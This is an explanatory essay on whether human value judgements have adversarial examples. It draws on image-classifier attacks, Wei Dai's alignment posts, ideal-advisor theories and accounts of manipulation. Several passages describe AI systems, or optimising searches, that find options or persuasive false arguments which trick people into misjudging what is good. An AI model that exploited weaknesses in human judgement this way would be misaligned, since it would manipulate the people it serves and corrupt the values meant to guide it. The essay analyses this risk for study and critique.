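# Do humans have adversarial examples? How value judgements can fail in unfamiliar situations

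## What does it mean to say that humans have adversarial examples?

An adversarial example is an input that a person or a search process has built or selected to make a judging system give a wrong verdict. The idea comes from machine learning, where researchers noticed in 2013 that they could make an image classifier, a program that labels pictures, mislabel a photograph by changing it too slightly for a person to see. Since 2018 some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, have argued that human value judgements have adversarial examples too. A value judgement is a verdict, reached by feeling or by reasoning, that something is good, bad, right, wrong or worth choosing. These researchers argue that evolution and upbringing shaped such judgements on a narrow range of situations, and that they may go badly wrong outside that range or when somebody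 looks for their weak points.

### A panda and a gibbon

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy give the standard illustration in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They took a photograph of a panda, which the classifier GoogLeNet labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence, and changed each pixel value by a tiny amount. The new picture looks the same to the human eye, but GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

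To the computer, the original image *x* is a long list of numbers, and the change *d* is a list of the same length. The altered image is *x* + *d*. The attacker keeps the change small by limiting the size of every entry of *d* to at most ε (epsilon). In the panda case ε was 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image can record. The altered image is an adversarial example if every entry of *d* stays within ε, *x* + *d* has the same true class as *x*, and the classifier gets *x* right but *x* + *d* wrong.

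Finding a suitable *d* takes one calculation. A number called the loss measures how wrong the network's output is on a given image, and calculus shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase it. The attacker changes every value by ε in the direction that increases the loss. Each change is negligible, but together they have a large effect because they all push the output the same way. The simplest possible classifier multiplies each of its *n* input numbers by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have an average size *m*, the attack moves the total by ε × *m* × *n*. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds about 150,000 numbers, so changing each by 0.007 moves the total by roughly a thousand times the average size of a weight. Random noise of the same strength has almost no effect because its pushes mostly cancel out, so an attacker has to search for a harmful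 direction.

Twelve years later, even classifiers trained specifically to resist such attacks still have this weakness. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) used four of them. The best one classified 79.7% of a sample of 1,000 photographs correctly, but only 62.3% when an attack could change each pixel value by up to 4/255. More training data helps, but with diminishing returns. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares 36 classifiers trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images and finds that robustness improves only logarithmically with the amount of training data.

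An adversarial example doesn't have to involve a small change, although the smallness of the change is what made the panda example famous. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) defines an adversarial example more broadly, as any input that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake. The paper sorts attacks by what the attacker is allowed to do. The strictest limit allows only changes that no human could detect. A looser one allows obvious changes that preserve the content, such as cropping a pirate stream of a boxing match to get it past a copyright filter. The loosest allows any input at all. The paper also notes that none of this is unique to machine learning, since camouflage and disguise deceive people.

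This section's definition is broader still, because it doesn't require an attacker who means harm. A shopkeeper who tries a hundred displays and keeps the one that sells most has selected an input for the response it produces, whatever their intentions. If that display sells well because it makes people misjudge the goods, it is an adversarial example. Optimisation pressure is how strongly a search selects for a particular response, and a machine that can try millions of variants exerts far more of it than a shopkeeper.

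### Errors close to the familiar and errors far from it

A judging system can also fail because the world has changed, even without a search for inputs that fool it. The system's training distribution is the range of situations that shaped it. For a classifier, these are the images it learned from, and for a person, they are the situations our ancestors lived in and those the person has lived through. A distribution shift is a change that gives the system inputs unlike those in its training distribution.

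The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of shift. In a covariate shift, new kinds of input appear, but the right answer to any given input stays the same. In a semantic shift, the relation between inputs and right answers changes. Someone who moves to a city from a village where every caller was a neighbour may meet both. He has to judge strangers whose manners he has never seen before (covariate shift), and a friendly knock, which at home meant a neighbour, may now mean a swindler (semantic shift). He may not realise at the time that either is a problem. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) warns that learning systems in unfamiliar conditions may perform badly and also wrongly assume that they are performing well.

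The altered panda picture is almost identical to one that the classifier gets right, but other errors occur on pictures far from anything familiar. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) started with random images, mutated them, kept whichever got a higher score from the network for some category, and repeated this for thousands of generations. People could not recognise anything in the resulting pictures. The method struggled with raw pixel noise, but after 20,000 generations it had produced static that the network labelled with at least 99% confidence for 45 of 1,000 categories. Pictures made of regular patterns did better, with a median confidence of 88% across all the categories.

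Errors of this kind may occur even on images that weren't bred to cause them. In *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, a short article on common misconceptions, Goodfellow reports that one network labelled about 70% of random noise samples "horse" with high confidence. He writes that classifiers mislabel most arbitrary points in the space of possible images, and he lists the idea that their errors are confined to small pockets as a myth.

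*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) treats the near and the far errors as two ends of one curve that plots accuracy against the size of the change. At one end, a tiny change to a picture makes the network replace a correct label with a wrong one. At the other, the change is so large that the picture looks like coloured noise, but the network still gives it the original label with nearly 100% confidence.

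The evidence needed to show that a person's value judgement is wrong depends on whether the case closely resembles another or is far from everything familiar. If someone gives opposite verdicts on two cases that differ only in irrelevant ways, such as their wording, an observer can know that at least one verdict is wrong without knowing which. A case far from everything familiar has no near-identical case to compare it with, so anyone who calls the verdict on it mistaken must first say what it should have been, and by what standard.

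### From image classifiers to human values

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes on AI alignment, applied the idea to human values in two posts on the AI Alignment Forum in December 2018. Gilmer and colleagues had pointed out five months earlier that people can be deceived when they classify things, whereas Dai wrote about what people want and approve of. In the first post, Dai proposed that many AI safety problems probably have counterparts in humans, so designers shouldn't start by assuming that humans are safe. In the second, *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, he observed that machine-learning systems tend to have trouble with adversarial examples and distribution shifts, and saw "no reason not to expect" the same of human values.

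He gives more than one kind of example. AI systems might give people new powers, or put them in unfamiliar circumstances, faster than their moral growth could keep up, so that their values gave more or less random answers. This is distribution shift, because nobody selected the situations to cause errors. He also imagined options that some parts of our motivation could not resist, such as stronger successors to video games and social media, and moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. Those would be adversarial examples proper if someone or something had picked them for their effect. The most interesting case is in between. An AI system that sincerely tries to find out what people like most could end up searching for options that trick people into liking them.

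In the discussion under the first post, Dai added a case that tests people's moral intuitions. You are playing a game on a very powerful future computer and discover that it has accidentally evolved creatures that seem to be sentient. May you shut it down? Does it matter whether you save it first, whether you ever mean to run it again, or whether identical copies of the creatures are living in other runs of the game? Dai noted that leaving the game running isn't safe either, because if shutting it down is permissible, you may be wasting resources that could do a lot of good. Nothing in anyone's ancestry or upbringing resembles this situation. But many readers will have no firm intuition about some of these questions, and people who know they don't know the answer haven't been misled, so the case supports Dai's view only to the extent that people feel sure and are wrong.

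Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whose own plans gave human judgement a large role, accepted that there are inputs on which people behave badly by the standards of the idealised selves they would endorse. But he asked Dai what the analogy with adversarial examples added to that point. The details of the problem and the available remedies looked to him quite different from those in machine-learning security.

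Dai answered that it had changed his view of how many possible inputs people handle badly. He had thought of people as something like ordinary software, which works nearly everywhere and has bugs in rare cases. Now he thought it more likely that people behave sensibly only within a small, hard-to-define region of possible inputs, with a lot of bad behaviour all around it. This is much worse than having bugs, because engineers can list bugs and fix or avoid them, whereas a person can leave the safe region without noticing, since it has no visible border. Dai concluded that human judgement deserves much more distrust than it gets, and that the problem would be harder to solve or avoid than he had thought.

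Dai's answer adds something to the truism about bad behaviour, but it is a guess. Goodfellow's remark about arbitrary points makes the same correction for image classifiers, but Goodfellow had a count of noise samples to support it, while Dai had only the analogy. Dai later wrote that he would love to see research that gave some empirical evidence of how much of a problem this really is. The size of the bad region also doesn't determine how much harm to expect. Most possible images are static that no camera will ever capture. If most possible situations would defeat human judgement, that matters to the extent that rapid change or a search leads people into them. Christiano described his remaining disagreement with Dai as a mild quantitative one about which problems are most important and most tractable.

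### Five claims in one sentence

"Humans have adversarial examples" can thus mean anything from a commonplace to something alarming. In rising order of ambition, it may mean that:

1. some inputs mislead some people;
2. for each person there is an input that misleads that person;
3. such inputs are common outside familiar situations;
4. a feasible search can find them;
5. one input misleads most people.

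A claim in this order can be true even if the one before it is false. In the panda case, harmful changes are extremely rare among all changes of that size, but one calculation still finds them, so a search can succeed where errors are uncommon. An input can also mislead most people even if the remaining few have no weak point at all.

That some inputs mislead some people needs a single well-documented case, and nobody in this debate doubts it. Every successful fraud will do.

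The claim about each person is much harder to test. Averages don't help, because a message that raises approval of a policy from 40% to 45% may have changed the minds of one person in twenty and had no effect on the rest. A proper test would tailor the input to each person and count how many resist. Even a person who resisted would not refute the claim, since the search may have been too weak. Machine-learning researchers have the same problem. Goodfellow reported that his group had found adversarial examples for every model it tested, which is strong evidence, but not proof, that all such models have them.

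To learn whether misleading inputs are common in unfamiliar situations, we would need a sample of such situations that nobody had picked for being confusing. Philosophers' puzzle cases don't qualify, because philosophers kept the ones that puzzled people. Even inputs that are rare in one sense can be common in another. The forum post *solving adversarial attacks in computer vision as a baby* points out that in a space with very many dimensions, a kind of input can be a tiny share of the whole and still exist in enormous numbers. The share is what matters for someone who meets new situations by chance, but the number may matter more if an enemy is searching for inputs that mislead them.

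Evidence about whether an attacker could feasibly find adversarial examples for humans has to specify how many attempts the attacker gets. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish an attacker who knows the system's insides from one who can only query it, perhaps a limited number of times. An attacker targeting people can only query them. Goodfellow notes that nobody can read off a brain's weights, so the calculation that produced the gibbon is unavailable. Each trial also takes time with a person who remembers the last one and may grow suspicious. But Dai points out that the attacker can easily measure success by checking whether the target has accepted the intended values. The informative experiments compare optimised inputs with ordinary ones of the same kind and record how success grows with the number of tries.

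An attacker who can't run enough trials on the target can search for misleading inputs using a substitute, such as other people or a computer model, and then try them on the target. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Human and Computer Vision* reports a 2018 experiment of this sort, in which images designed to fool computer models also influenced people who had little time to look. This method works only to the extent that the substitute and the target share weaknesses, so it matters a lot whether misleading inputs are universal or person-specific. An attacker who finds a universal input can broadcast it and mislead most people, whereas a person-specific input works on only one person and the attacker must search again for the next.

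(The machine-learning term "universal perturbation" means something else. As *Efficient Visualization of Neural Networks with Generative Models and Adversarial Perturbations* (2024) explains, it is one pattern of noise that misleads a network when added to many different images. The proper counterpart of a universal input is an image that misleads many different networks.)

To test for universal inputs, an experimenter would search for misleading inputs using one group of people, try them on a new group, and report what share of the new group they misled. Results for networks are mixed. Goodfellow and colleagues found that networks with different designs often misclassify the same slightly altered image. Networks share fewer errors on inputs far from familiar ones. Nguyen and colleagues bred some pictures that fooled two networks and others that fooled only the one they were bred on. In Borji's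 tests, a second network also kept the original label on about 97% of heavily altered images of handwritten digits, 36% of small colour pictures, and 10% of full-sized photographs. If human errors followed that pattern, the strangest situations would mislead each person in a different way.

There is some reason to think people are more alike than that. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 odd-looking images by steering an image generator towards pictures on which two classifiers disagreed, and asked 60 participants to choose between the two labels. Two participants who saw the same image agreed 81.3% of the time on average, while 17 other classifiers, not used to make the images, matched a participant's choice only 67.3% of the time. This agreement doesn't show that the participants were right, but it suggests that, at least for strange pictures, an input that misleads one person has a fair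 chance of misleading another. However, the participants were choosing between labels such as "lion" and "garbage truck", and people disagree a good deal more about what is good.

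## What would make a value judgement a mistake?

An image classifier errs when its label differs from the true one, or from the one that people would give. When Dai published his posts, a reader asked what the equivalent could be for human values, and how a person's values could be misaligned with themselves. For anyone building an AI system to serve those values, they seem to be the ground truth, meaning the correct answers that researchers score a system against. They might fail to match an objective morality, if there is one, but then AI should serve that morality instead. They might also conflict with each other or keep changing, but the reader took those to be different problems.

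Dai replied that he had no formal account, but he suspected that our values respond more or less at random outside the small region where they make sense. If so, it didn't seem right to him to treat those random responses as someone's "real values" and maximise them. The reader, unsatisfied, asked whether every basic value is arbitrary, since the reasons for valuing things must stop somewhere. The reader also expected to feel indifferent between two completely alien situations instead of ranking them at random. An argument that ended this indifference, the reader thought, would probably do so by changing the reader's beliefs about the situations rather than the reader's values.

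Dai answered that some values seem more arbitrary than others. A value learned in childhood about familiar situations seems less arbitrary than one caused by a cosmic ray hitting the brain, and a value produced by random extrapolation is more like the second kind. He also came to think that we apply our values to our mental models of situations, not to the situations directly. If a situation is too alien, we can't model it properly and so can't evaluate it at all. Adversarial examples could work by attacking this model-building process. He suggested that many ineffective charities may in effect be adversarial examples for the part of the brain that estimates how much our actions help others.

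The charity example answers the objection better than the cosmic ray example does. A donor who wants to help people but gives to a charity that helps nobody has made a mistake by her own values, and we don't need a theory of objective morality to see that. Most value judgements similarly depend on beliefs that can be false. But some disagreements would remain even if everyone had the facts right, and calling a value judgement mistaken in those cases requires a standard to measure it against.

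### Five standards of error

One possibility is that a value judgement is a mistake when it conflicts with a moral truth that holds whatever anybody thinks about it. If such a truth exists, a value judgement can be wrong in the same way that the label "gibbon" was wrong. The main difficulty is that people have no agreed way to find out what the moral truth is, whereas they can check a label by looking at the animal. Dale and Saad's *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* discusses arguments that at least some of our values are untrustworthy because of how natural selection shaped them. Selection favoured values that helped our ancestors leave descendants, and would have done so whether or not those values were true. This is a bigger worry than Dai's, because a successful debunking argument would apply to familiar situations too.

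Many philosophers have instead looked for a standard within the person. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, starts with someone who wants to drink from a glass of bleach because she thinks it holds water. What is good for her can't simply be what she desires. Perhaps it is what she would desire if she were fully informed. But someone who wants to see a film has good reason to look up when it starts, and a fully informed version of her wouldn't want to, because she would already know. The usual solution is to ask what the informed version would advise the real person to want.

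Rosati (1995) calls these theories "Ideal Advisor" accounts. In Peter Railton's 1986 version, a person's good is what he would want himself to want if he knew everything about himself and his circumstances, pictured it vividly, and made no errors of reasoning. Michael Smith gives a similar account of what people have reason to do, and expects that fully rational people would agree. Roderick Firth's ideal observer (1952) judges right and wrong for everyone, and is impartial and fully informed about non-moral facts. *Moral Response-Dependence, Ideal Observers, and the Motive of Duty* (2004) places ideal-observer theories, along with divine command theories, in a wider family of theories that define morality by the responses of certain individuals.

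Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the fully informed advisor is unworkable. He has four main objections:

1. A person's outlook changes over time, so she has a different advisor for each moment of her life, and they may disagree.
2. Some lives can be judged only by living them, and living one may spoil the advisor's judgement of another. The advisor would have to live each life, forget it, and recover all the memories at the end. But a remembered life may look quite different from the same life as she lived it.
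3. All this might drive the advisor mad.
4. After experiencing perfection, the advisor might decide that the ordinary person is so limited that she would be better off dead.

*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* considers replacing the single advisor with a parliament. Its members would be many versions of the person, each of whom has lived a different life, and they would vote and bargain. They could settle disagreements this way without anyone having to live several lives and forget them. But no member could compare all the lives, and the parliament might still look down on ordinary existence. *Against utilitarianism*, a summary of the debate, replies more generally that Sobel's argument relies on the premise that the advisor must never err. If we only want to know whether somebody made a mistake about a particular glass, an advisor who knows what is in it is enough.

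Murphy (1999) quotes a remark by Sobel that is harder to answer. Sobel says that the limitations removed by idealisation help to shape our capacity to value things. An advisor with vivid knowledge of every possible life would be further outside the human training distribution than anyone who has ever lived. If Dai is right that human judgement fails in unfamiliar conditions, we have little reason to trust that advisor's judgement.

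Rosati asks why the advisor's opinion should have any authority over the actual person. Norlin (1995) summarises her argument as saying that a person's good must connect with what she cares about. According to Beaulieu's *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Rosati also thinks these accounts identify a person with her current motivations, and so can't properly handle the question of what kind of person to be. A lazy person, for example, might have an ideal of herself as hard-working. Beaulieu answers by counting such ideals among the person's motivations, so that the advisor has them too.

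The philosopher David Enoch has asked why anyone who thinks that our responses create value should idealise them at all. He argues that it makes sense to keep a watch's battery charged because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a flat battery couldn't make the watch wrong. One reply compares value to colour. Even if being red is only a matter of looking red to people, we can still mean people with normal sight in daylight. But Dai most needs the comparison for situations that no one has ever faced, and nobody has said what the equivalent of daylight would be for judging those. Enoch and Sobel have argued about this at length, and Enoch's *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* is the most recent work in their debate cited here.

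By the more modest standard of consistency, it is a mistake to give different verdicts on two descriptions of the same case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) mentions evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation when it is described as having a "90% survival rate" than when the same operation is described as having a "10% fatality rate". This test appeals to experimenters because it needs no theory of what is good. But it doesn't settle which verdict to keep, and it misses anyone who is consistently wrong. The two descriptions also have to give the same information. A patient who takes the surgeon's wording as a hint about the surgeon's opinion may have good reason to respond differently.

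We could also ask the person later whether her choice was a mistake, but whatever changed her choice may also have changed how she judges it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, points out in a comment on the ideal-advisor essay that a version of himself addicted to heroin would think heroin a great idea, and he doesn't want that to count as a reason to give him heroin. People also change their minds more than once, so the answer may depend on when we ask.

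Finally, a value judgement may sometimes have no fact to get wrong. A commenter on *Against utilitarianism* compares the value of a life with baldness. Just as a good definition of "bald" shouldn't count every head as either bald or not bald, two lives may be incomparable if some well-informed versions of a person recommend one and some the other. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith goes further in *Subjectivism and moral authority*. He imagines Clippy, a machine that wants only paperclips and would still want them after perfect reflection, and considers the view that no independent "value reality" makes Clippy wrong and us right.

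It is hard to know where to stop with this last standard. *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006) argues against the view that whatever you disapprove of is wrong for you. If that view were true, you would already be as morally discerning as you could be, and reflection would be pointless. That is a good reason to want some room for error, but it doesn't show that there is any. Someone can hold that a few hard cases have no answer without holding that every answer is right.

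### Four cases

A shopper in a food hall orders the first dish on the menu, and would have ordered a different dish if it had been listed first. A woman joins a strict new religion and gives up her career and most of her friends. Ten years later she is happy and sure that she chose well, though her earlier self would have been appalled.

The other two cases involve citizens in different towns who hear the same speech against a local tax. Both supported the tax because they thought it helped the poor. The speaker cites figures to argue that it mostly hurts the poor, and both citizens turn against it. In one town the figures are true and the argument is sound, but in the other the speaker made the figures up.

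| Standard | Shopper | Convert | Citizen given true figures | Citizen given false figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral truth | Wrong if another dish was really the better choice | Depends on whether her new life is really better | Right, if a tax that hurts the poor is bad | Probably wrong, but could be right by luck |
| Idealised version of the person | Wrong if she would advise another dish | Depends on which version gives the advice | Right | Wrong, unless she would oppose the tax for other reasons |
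| Consistency | Wrong on at least one menu, unless the dishes tie | No error found | No error found | No error found |
| Later judgement | No error unless she regrets it | No error while she remains content | No error while she remains convinced | No error until she learns the truth |
| No fact to get wrong | No error if neither dish is better | No error if the lives are incomparable | Can't settle the case, because the figures are true or false | Can't settle the case, because the figures are true or false |

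The two citizens may have reasoned equally well and feel equally sure, so checking their opinions for consistency can't distinguish them. Asking them later won't help either, unless the second citizen has learned about the figures. An informed version of her would spot the problem at once. She lacks only one fact, so Sobel's worries about living every possible life hardly matter here.

For the shopper, by contrast, consistency is the standard most likely to reveal an error, since she may enjoy her lunch and never regret it. But if she liked two dishes equally and let the menu order break the tie, she made no mistake. So an experiment showing that menu order changes what people buy doesn't by itself show that anyone chose badly. The experimenter would also have to show that the customers had a preference and that the order overrode it.

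The standards disagree most about the convert. Her earlier self might advise against the religion even if she knew how happy it would make her, just as Yudkowsky rejects the addict's enthusiasm for heroin. Her present self might advise her to stay, even knowing everything her earlier self cared about. If she joined because of a prophecy that turned out to be false, she resembles the citizen who heard false figures. If she has no false beliefs, the question is whether devotion and fellowship are worth giving up a career and old friends for, and people who agree on all the facts could answer it differently. Calling her conversion a mistake would then require either a moral truth or a reason to prefer one self's advice to the other's.

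### Persuasion and manipulation

Perhaps we should look at how the convert changed her mind rather than at the view she ended up with. Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion, which gives people reasons, and from coercion, which forces them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy begins with examples of manipulation such as guilt trips, exaggeration, nagging, and making people doubt their own judgement. Philosophers don't agree on what these have in common.

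One idea is that manipulation bypasses reason. That would fit subliminal advertising, if it worked as well as people imagine, but it fits guilt trips less well, since the victim usually notices the guilt trip and thinks about it. Non-rational influence also isn't always manipulative. Graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking aren't necessarily manipulative, even if they give a smoker no new information, and people dress up for job interviews without manipulating anyone.

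Another account treats manipulation as trickery, which leads someone into a false belief, an unsuitable emotion, or attention to the wrong things. Iago does all of this to Othello. Michael Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, calls trickery the most influential account, though he argues that it fails. Trickery doesn't easily explain nagging and peer pressure, which needn't deceive anybody. A third group of philosophers treats manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion, which covers nagging but not Iago's trickery.

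Some accounts of manipulation try to cover both trickery and pressure. Joel Rudinow proposed in 1978 that manipulation works by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. More recently, Robert Noggle argues that it works by inducing mistakes, with trickery producing a faulty state of mind and pressure getting people to act against their better judgement. Shlomo Cohen thinks that manipulation has no sharp boundary, only influences that resemble the clear cases more or less closely. The most useful idea here for understanding adversarial examples is that a manipulator exploits a weakness in someone's judgement instead of giving relevant reasons.

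Manipulation in this sense doesn't always produce a mistaken verdict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to go back. A friend who manipulates her into staying away may well help her choose rightly. People can also be misled without being manipulated, as the second citizen would have been if the speaker had believed the false figures.

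A menu in alphabetical order may affect the shopper exactly as much as one that a manager arranged to sell the most expensive dish, but only the manager might be manipulating her. Some people defend such arrangements by saying that something has to come first. The encyclopedia's answer is that passengers on a crowded train can't avoid bumping into each other, but this doesn't excuse a man who deliberately bumps his rival for a job out the door.

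Most of these accounts assume a manipulator with intentions, so they are hard to apply to a search that simply keeps whatever sells. Klenk's own 2022 account fits better. He thinks manipulators disregard whether their method reveals reasons to the person they are influencing, which could describe a shopkeeper who tries a hundred displays and looks only at the takings. Dai argues that there is also a practical problem, because attackers can easily measure their success, while a defender has to distinguish manipulation from useful information. It is unclear how to program a machine to do that, and if Cohen is right, there is no exact boundary to program.

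Even a large change of mind is not in itself evidence of error. *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (Loeb, 1995) gives examples of changes for the better. A thirsty man stops wanting a drink when he learns that it is poison. Someone who wants to see a man hanged stops wanting this when they learn that the man is the defence attorney, not the accused. The citizen who heard true figures also changed her mind for the better, even if the speaker had tested every sentence for its effect.

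So an experiment that counts how many people a message persuades measures how persuasive the message is, not how often it misleads. A better experiment would give some people true claims and others false ones, in equally persuasive language, and test whether the truth of the claims affected how many people believed them. Similarly, the convert's transformation counts as value corruption only if it lasts and fails a standard we are prepared to defend.

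### When reflection is open to attack

Even if the convert thinks carefully about her new life and still approves of it, her approval doesn't settle whether she is mistaken. The wrong yet persuasive moral arguments that worry Dai would work on people while they reflect. Someone misled in this way would endorse the result as sincerely as someone who had reflected well, so we can't tell from the convert's endorsement whether her reflection went wrong. Asking her to reflect on her reflection doesn't solve the problem, because the second reflection could go wrong in the same way.

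Appealing to an idealised human, who has plenty of time and information and faces no harmful pressure, may not escape the problem, because a real person has to decide which pressures are harmful. The convert might prescribe a year of prayer, while her sceptical brother might prescribe a year away from the congregation. Each would probably arrive at an idealised version of the convert who agreed with them. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith lists circularity among the problems with such views and doubts that idealised values can serve as a privileged and authoritative standard.

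A commenter on Carlsmith's essay suggests taking small steps. We might first remove the most obvious problems, such as the danger of extinction or destructive conflict, and let the people who are then better off decide what to improve next. This seems safer than jumping straight to a perfect judge. But the commenter grants that even the simple steps involve value judgements, and that the method becomes less useful once the obvious problems are gone.

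Another reader put a dilemma to Dai. If some situations mislead us in ways that we can never identify, the problem is hopeless, but if we can identify all of them, our complete values were never really fooled. This leaves out the cases that matter most, which are errors that somebody could eventually discover but that can do a great deal of harm first. A fraud victim may understand the trick perfectly the day after she has paid, and a friend may see it while she can't.

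The regress also does not make reflection worthless. Nobody can show that memory is reliable without relying on memory at some point, yet people check their memories against documents and other witnesses. Agreement is good evidence when the same cause is unlikely to have misled all the sources. The convert would learn little by asking ten fellow members whether she chose well if the same recruiters had persuaded all of them. Whether people have independent checks on their values in practice is an empirical question.

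## Does the argument from machine learning carry over to people?

Dai had little more than an analogy to go on when he suggested that human values fail outside a small region of familiar inputs. The argument behind the analogy has four premises:

1. Judging systems that learn from examples make errors on inputs unlike those that shaped them.
2. A limited range of situations shaped human value judgement.
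3. Nothing we know of exempts human value judgement from the errors that other learned judges make.
4. A strong enough search will find the inputs that cause such errors.

If all four premises are true, we should expect a strong enough search to find situations, descriptions or arguments that make people misjudge what is good. This isn't a proof, because the third premise is only that nobody has found a reason to exempt people. The argument also doesn't establish how strong the search would have to be, or whether anyone could carry it out.

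### Is the weakness a passing defect?

Image classifiers make errors on unfamiliar inputs even when nobody is attacking them. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) found that a classifier labelled 57% of very noisy photographs correctly. On a public copy of the same test, which stores the noisy pictures as compressed files, it labelled only 10% correctly. People can hardly see the difference, but compression changed the classifier's label for one picture from "space shuttle" (99% confidence) to "submarine" (52%).

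But if better engineering will soon remove such errors, they are evidence more about immature technology than about judges in general. Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed in 2018 about whether it would. Yudkowsky expected the standard way of training networks to leave "weird squiggles" in whatever they learn, meaning special inputs that look ordinary but break the network. He didn't think any realistic amount of computing power would remove them. Christiano guessed that classifying every slightly altered picture correctly takes a bigger network and more data than classifying most of them correctly. He thought adversarial training would probably work with a big enough network and enough data. In adversarial training, designers attack the network while it is learning and teach it the right answer to each attack.

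Zack Davis (2024), in *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, leaned towards Christiano's view. He pointed to a classifier of handwritten digits that Aleksander Madry and colleagues had trained in this way. An attacker could fool it only with changes that meant something to people, such as deleting part of a 9's loop to make a 7 or a 4. He also cited an experiment in which pictures designed to fool hardened networks also changed people's answers. He took this as a clue that the errors have ordinary causes and that better, perhaps more expensive, training can fix them.

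One reader replied that adversarial training only treats symptoms. It also requires the designers to specify what an attacker may do and to know the right answers. They can assume that a tiny change to a photograph doesn't change its correct label, but for values they would have to ask people how good each strange situation is, and people may have adversarial examples of their own. Another reader was more hopeful, because a very large network had judged objects by shape instead of texture 87% of the time, close to the 96% for people.

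The measurements partly support each side. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) tested networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny pictures in ten categories. Their best network classified 74% of the pictures correctly under attack. They predicted that accuracy would rise slowly with more computing power and level off at about 90%. They also predicted that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of the time.

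But people don't score 100% on this test either. Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked pictures that had fooled their network. They averaged about 90% overall, assuming they would have got all the other pictures right. Some of their errors came from faults in the test, because many of the pictures they missed no longer showed the thing named in the label. However, the attacker designed these pictures to fool a network, and pictures designed to fool the three people might have fooled them more often.

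More recent work is less encouraging about defences. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call robustness to small changes largely unsolved even for simple classifiers. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes a recurring pattern in which researchers announce a defence and stronger attacks then defeat it. In thirteen years, researchers have reduced the weakness but not eliminated it. That is good evidence that the first premise holds for existing machines, but weaker evidence that it holds for every possible learner.

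### Why do the errors exist?

Whether people share the weakness depends partly on its cause, which researchers still disagree about. Davis describes one explanation, that networks rely on fine patterns that people don't notice but that do predict what a picture shows. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues tested this by altering pictures until a network gave the wrong label, then training a new network on the altered pictures with those wrong labels. To a person, the training set would have looked like birds labelled "bicycle" and bicycles labelled "bird". The new network still did well on ordinary pictures, so the hidden patterns must have carried real information.

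If this explanation is right, a classifier that labels the altered panda a gibbon is working normally, using a cue that is reliable on ordinary pictures but easy to fake. People rely on such cues too. For example, a confident manner accompanies knowledge often enough to be worth noticing, but swindlers can fake it.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) propose superposition as a cause of adversarial examples. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap. This works because few features are active at once, so they rarely interfere much. But an attacker can slightly activate many overlapping features, and the interference adds up to a large error. In small artificial networks that represented 100 features with 20 units, more overlap made the networks easier to attack, and adversarial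 training reduced the overlap. In a real image classifier, Gorton and Lewis could test only whether adversarial training reduced overlap, and only indirectly.

This argument would carry over to people if brains also save space by overlapping their representations, and if the overlap affects value judgements. Neither experiment is evidence for or against this. Some researchers have looked to the geometry of high-dimensional spaces for a more general cause of adversarial examples, one that wouldn't depend on how a judge works internally.

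### Errors under noise imply errors nearby

Ford and colleagues noticed that if a classifier sometimes errs on randomly altered copies of a picture, we should expect it to err on some copy that is altered far less. Suppose a picture consists of *n* numbers, and we add separate noise to each, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation *s*. The classifier labels the clean picture correctly but gets 1% of the noisy copies wrong.

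Let's also suppose that the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, like a wall. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the wall can carry the picture across it. This part follows a bell curve with standard deviation *s*, however large *n* is, and 1% of draws from such a curve exceed 2.33*s*. So the wall must be 2.33*s* away. In general,

distance to the nearest error = −*s* × Φ⁻¹(error rate),

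where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For an error rate of 0.01 it gives −2.33.

The noise vector as a whole is much longer than that. By Pythagoras's theorem, *n* independent changes of typical size *s* give it a length of about *s*√*n*.

| Numbers in the input | Typical length of the noise | Distance to the nearest error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.7*s* | 2.33*s* | 0.7 |
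| 3,072 (a CIFAR-10 picture) | 55*s* | 2.33*s* | 24 |
| 150,528 (a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels) | 388*s* | 2.33*s* | 167 |

For the largest picture, the nearest error is 167 times closer to the original than a typical noisy copy is. Noise mostly moves the picture parallel to the error boundary, whereas an attacker moves it straight towards the boundary. Making fewer errors on noisy copies helps surprisingly little. Even if the classifier erred on one noisy copy in a billion, the boundary would still be only 6*s* away.

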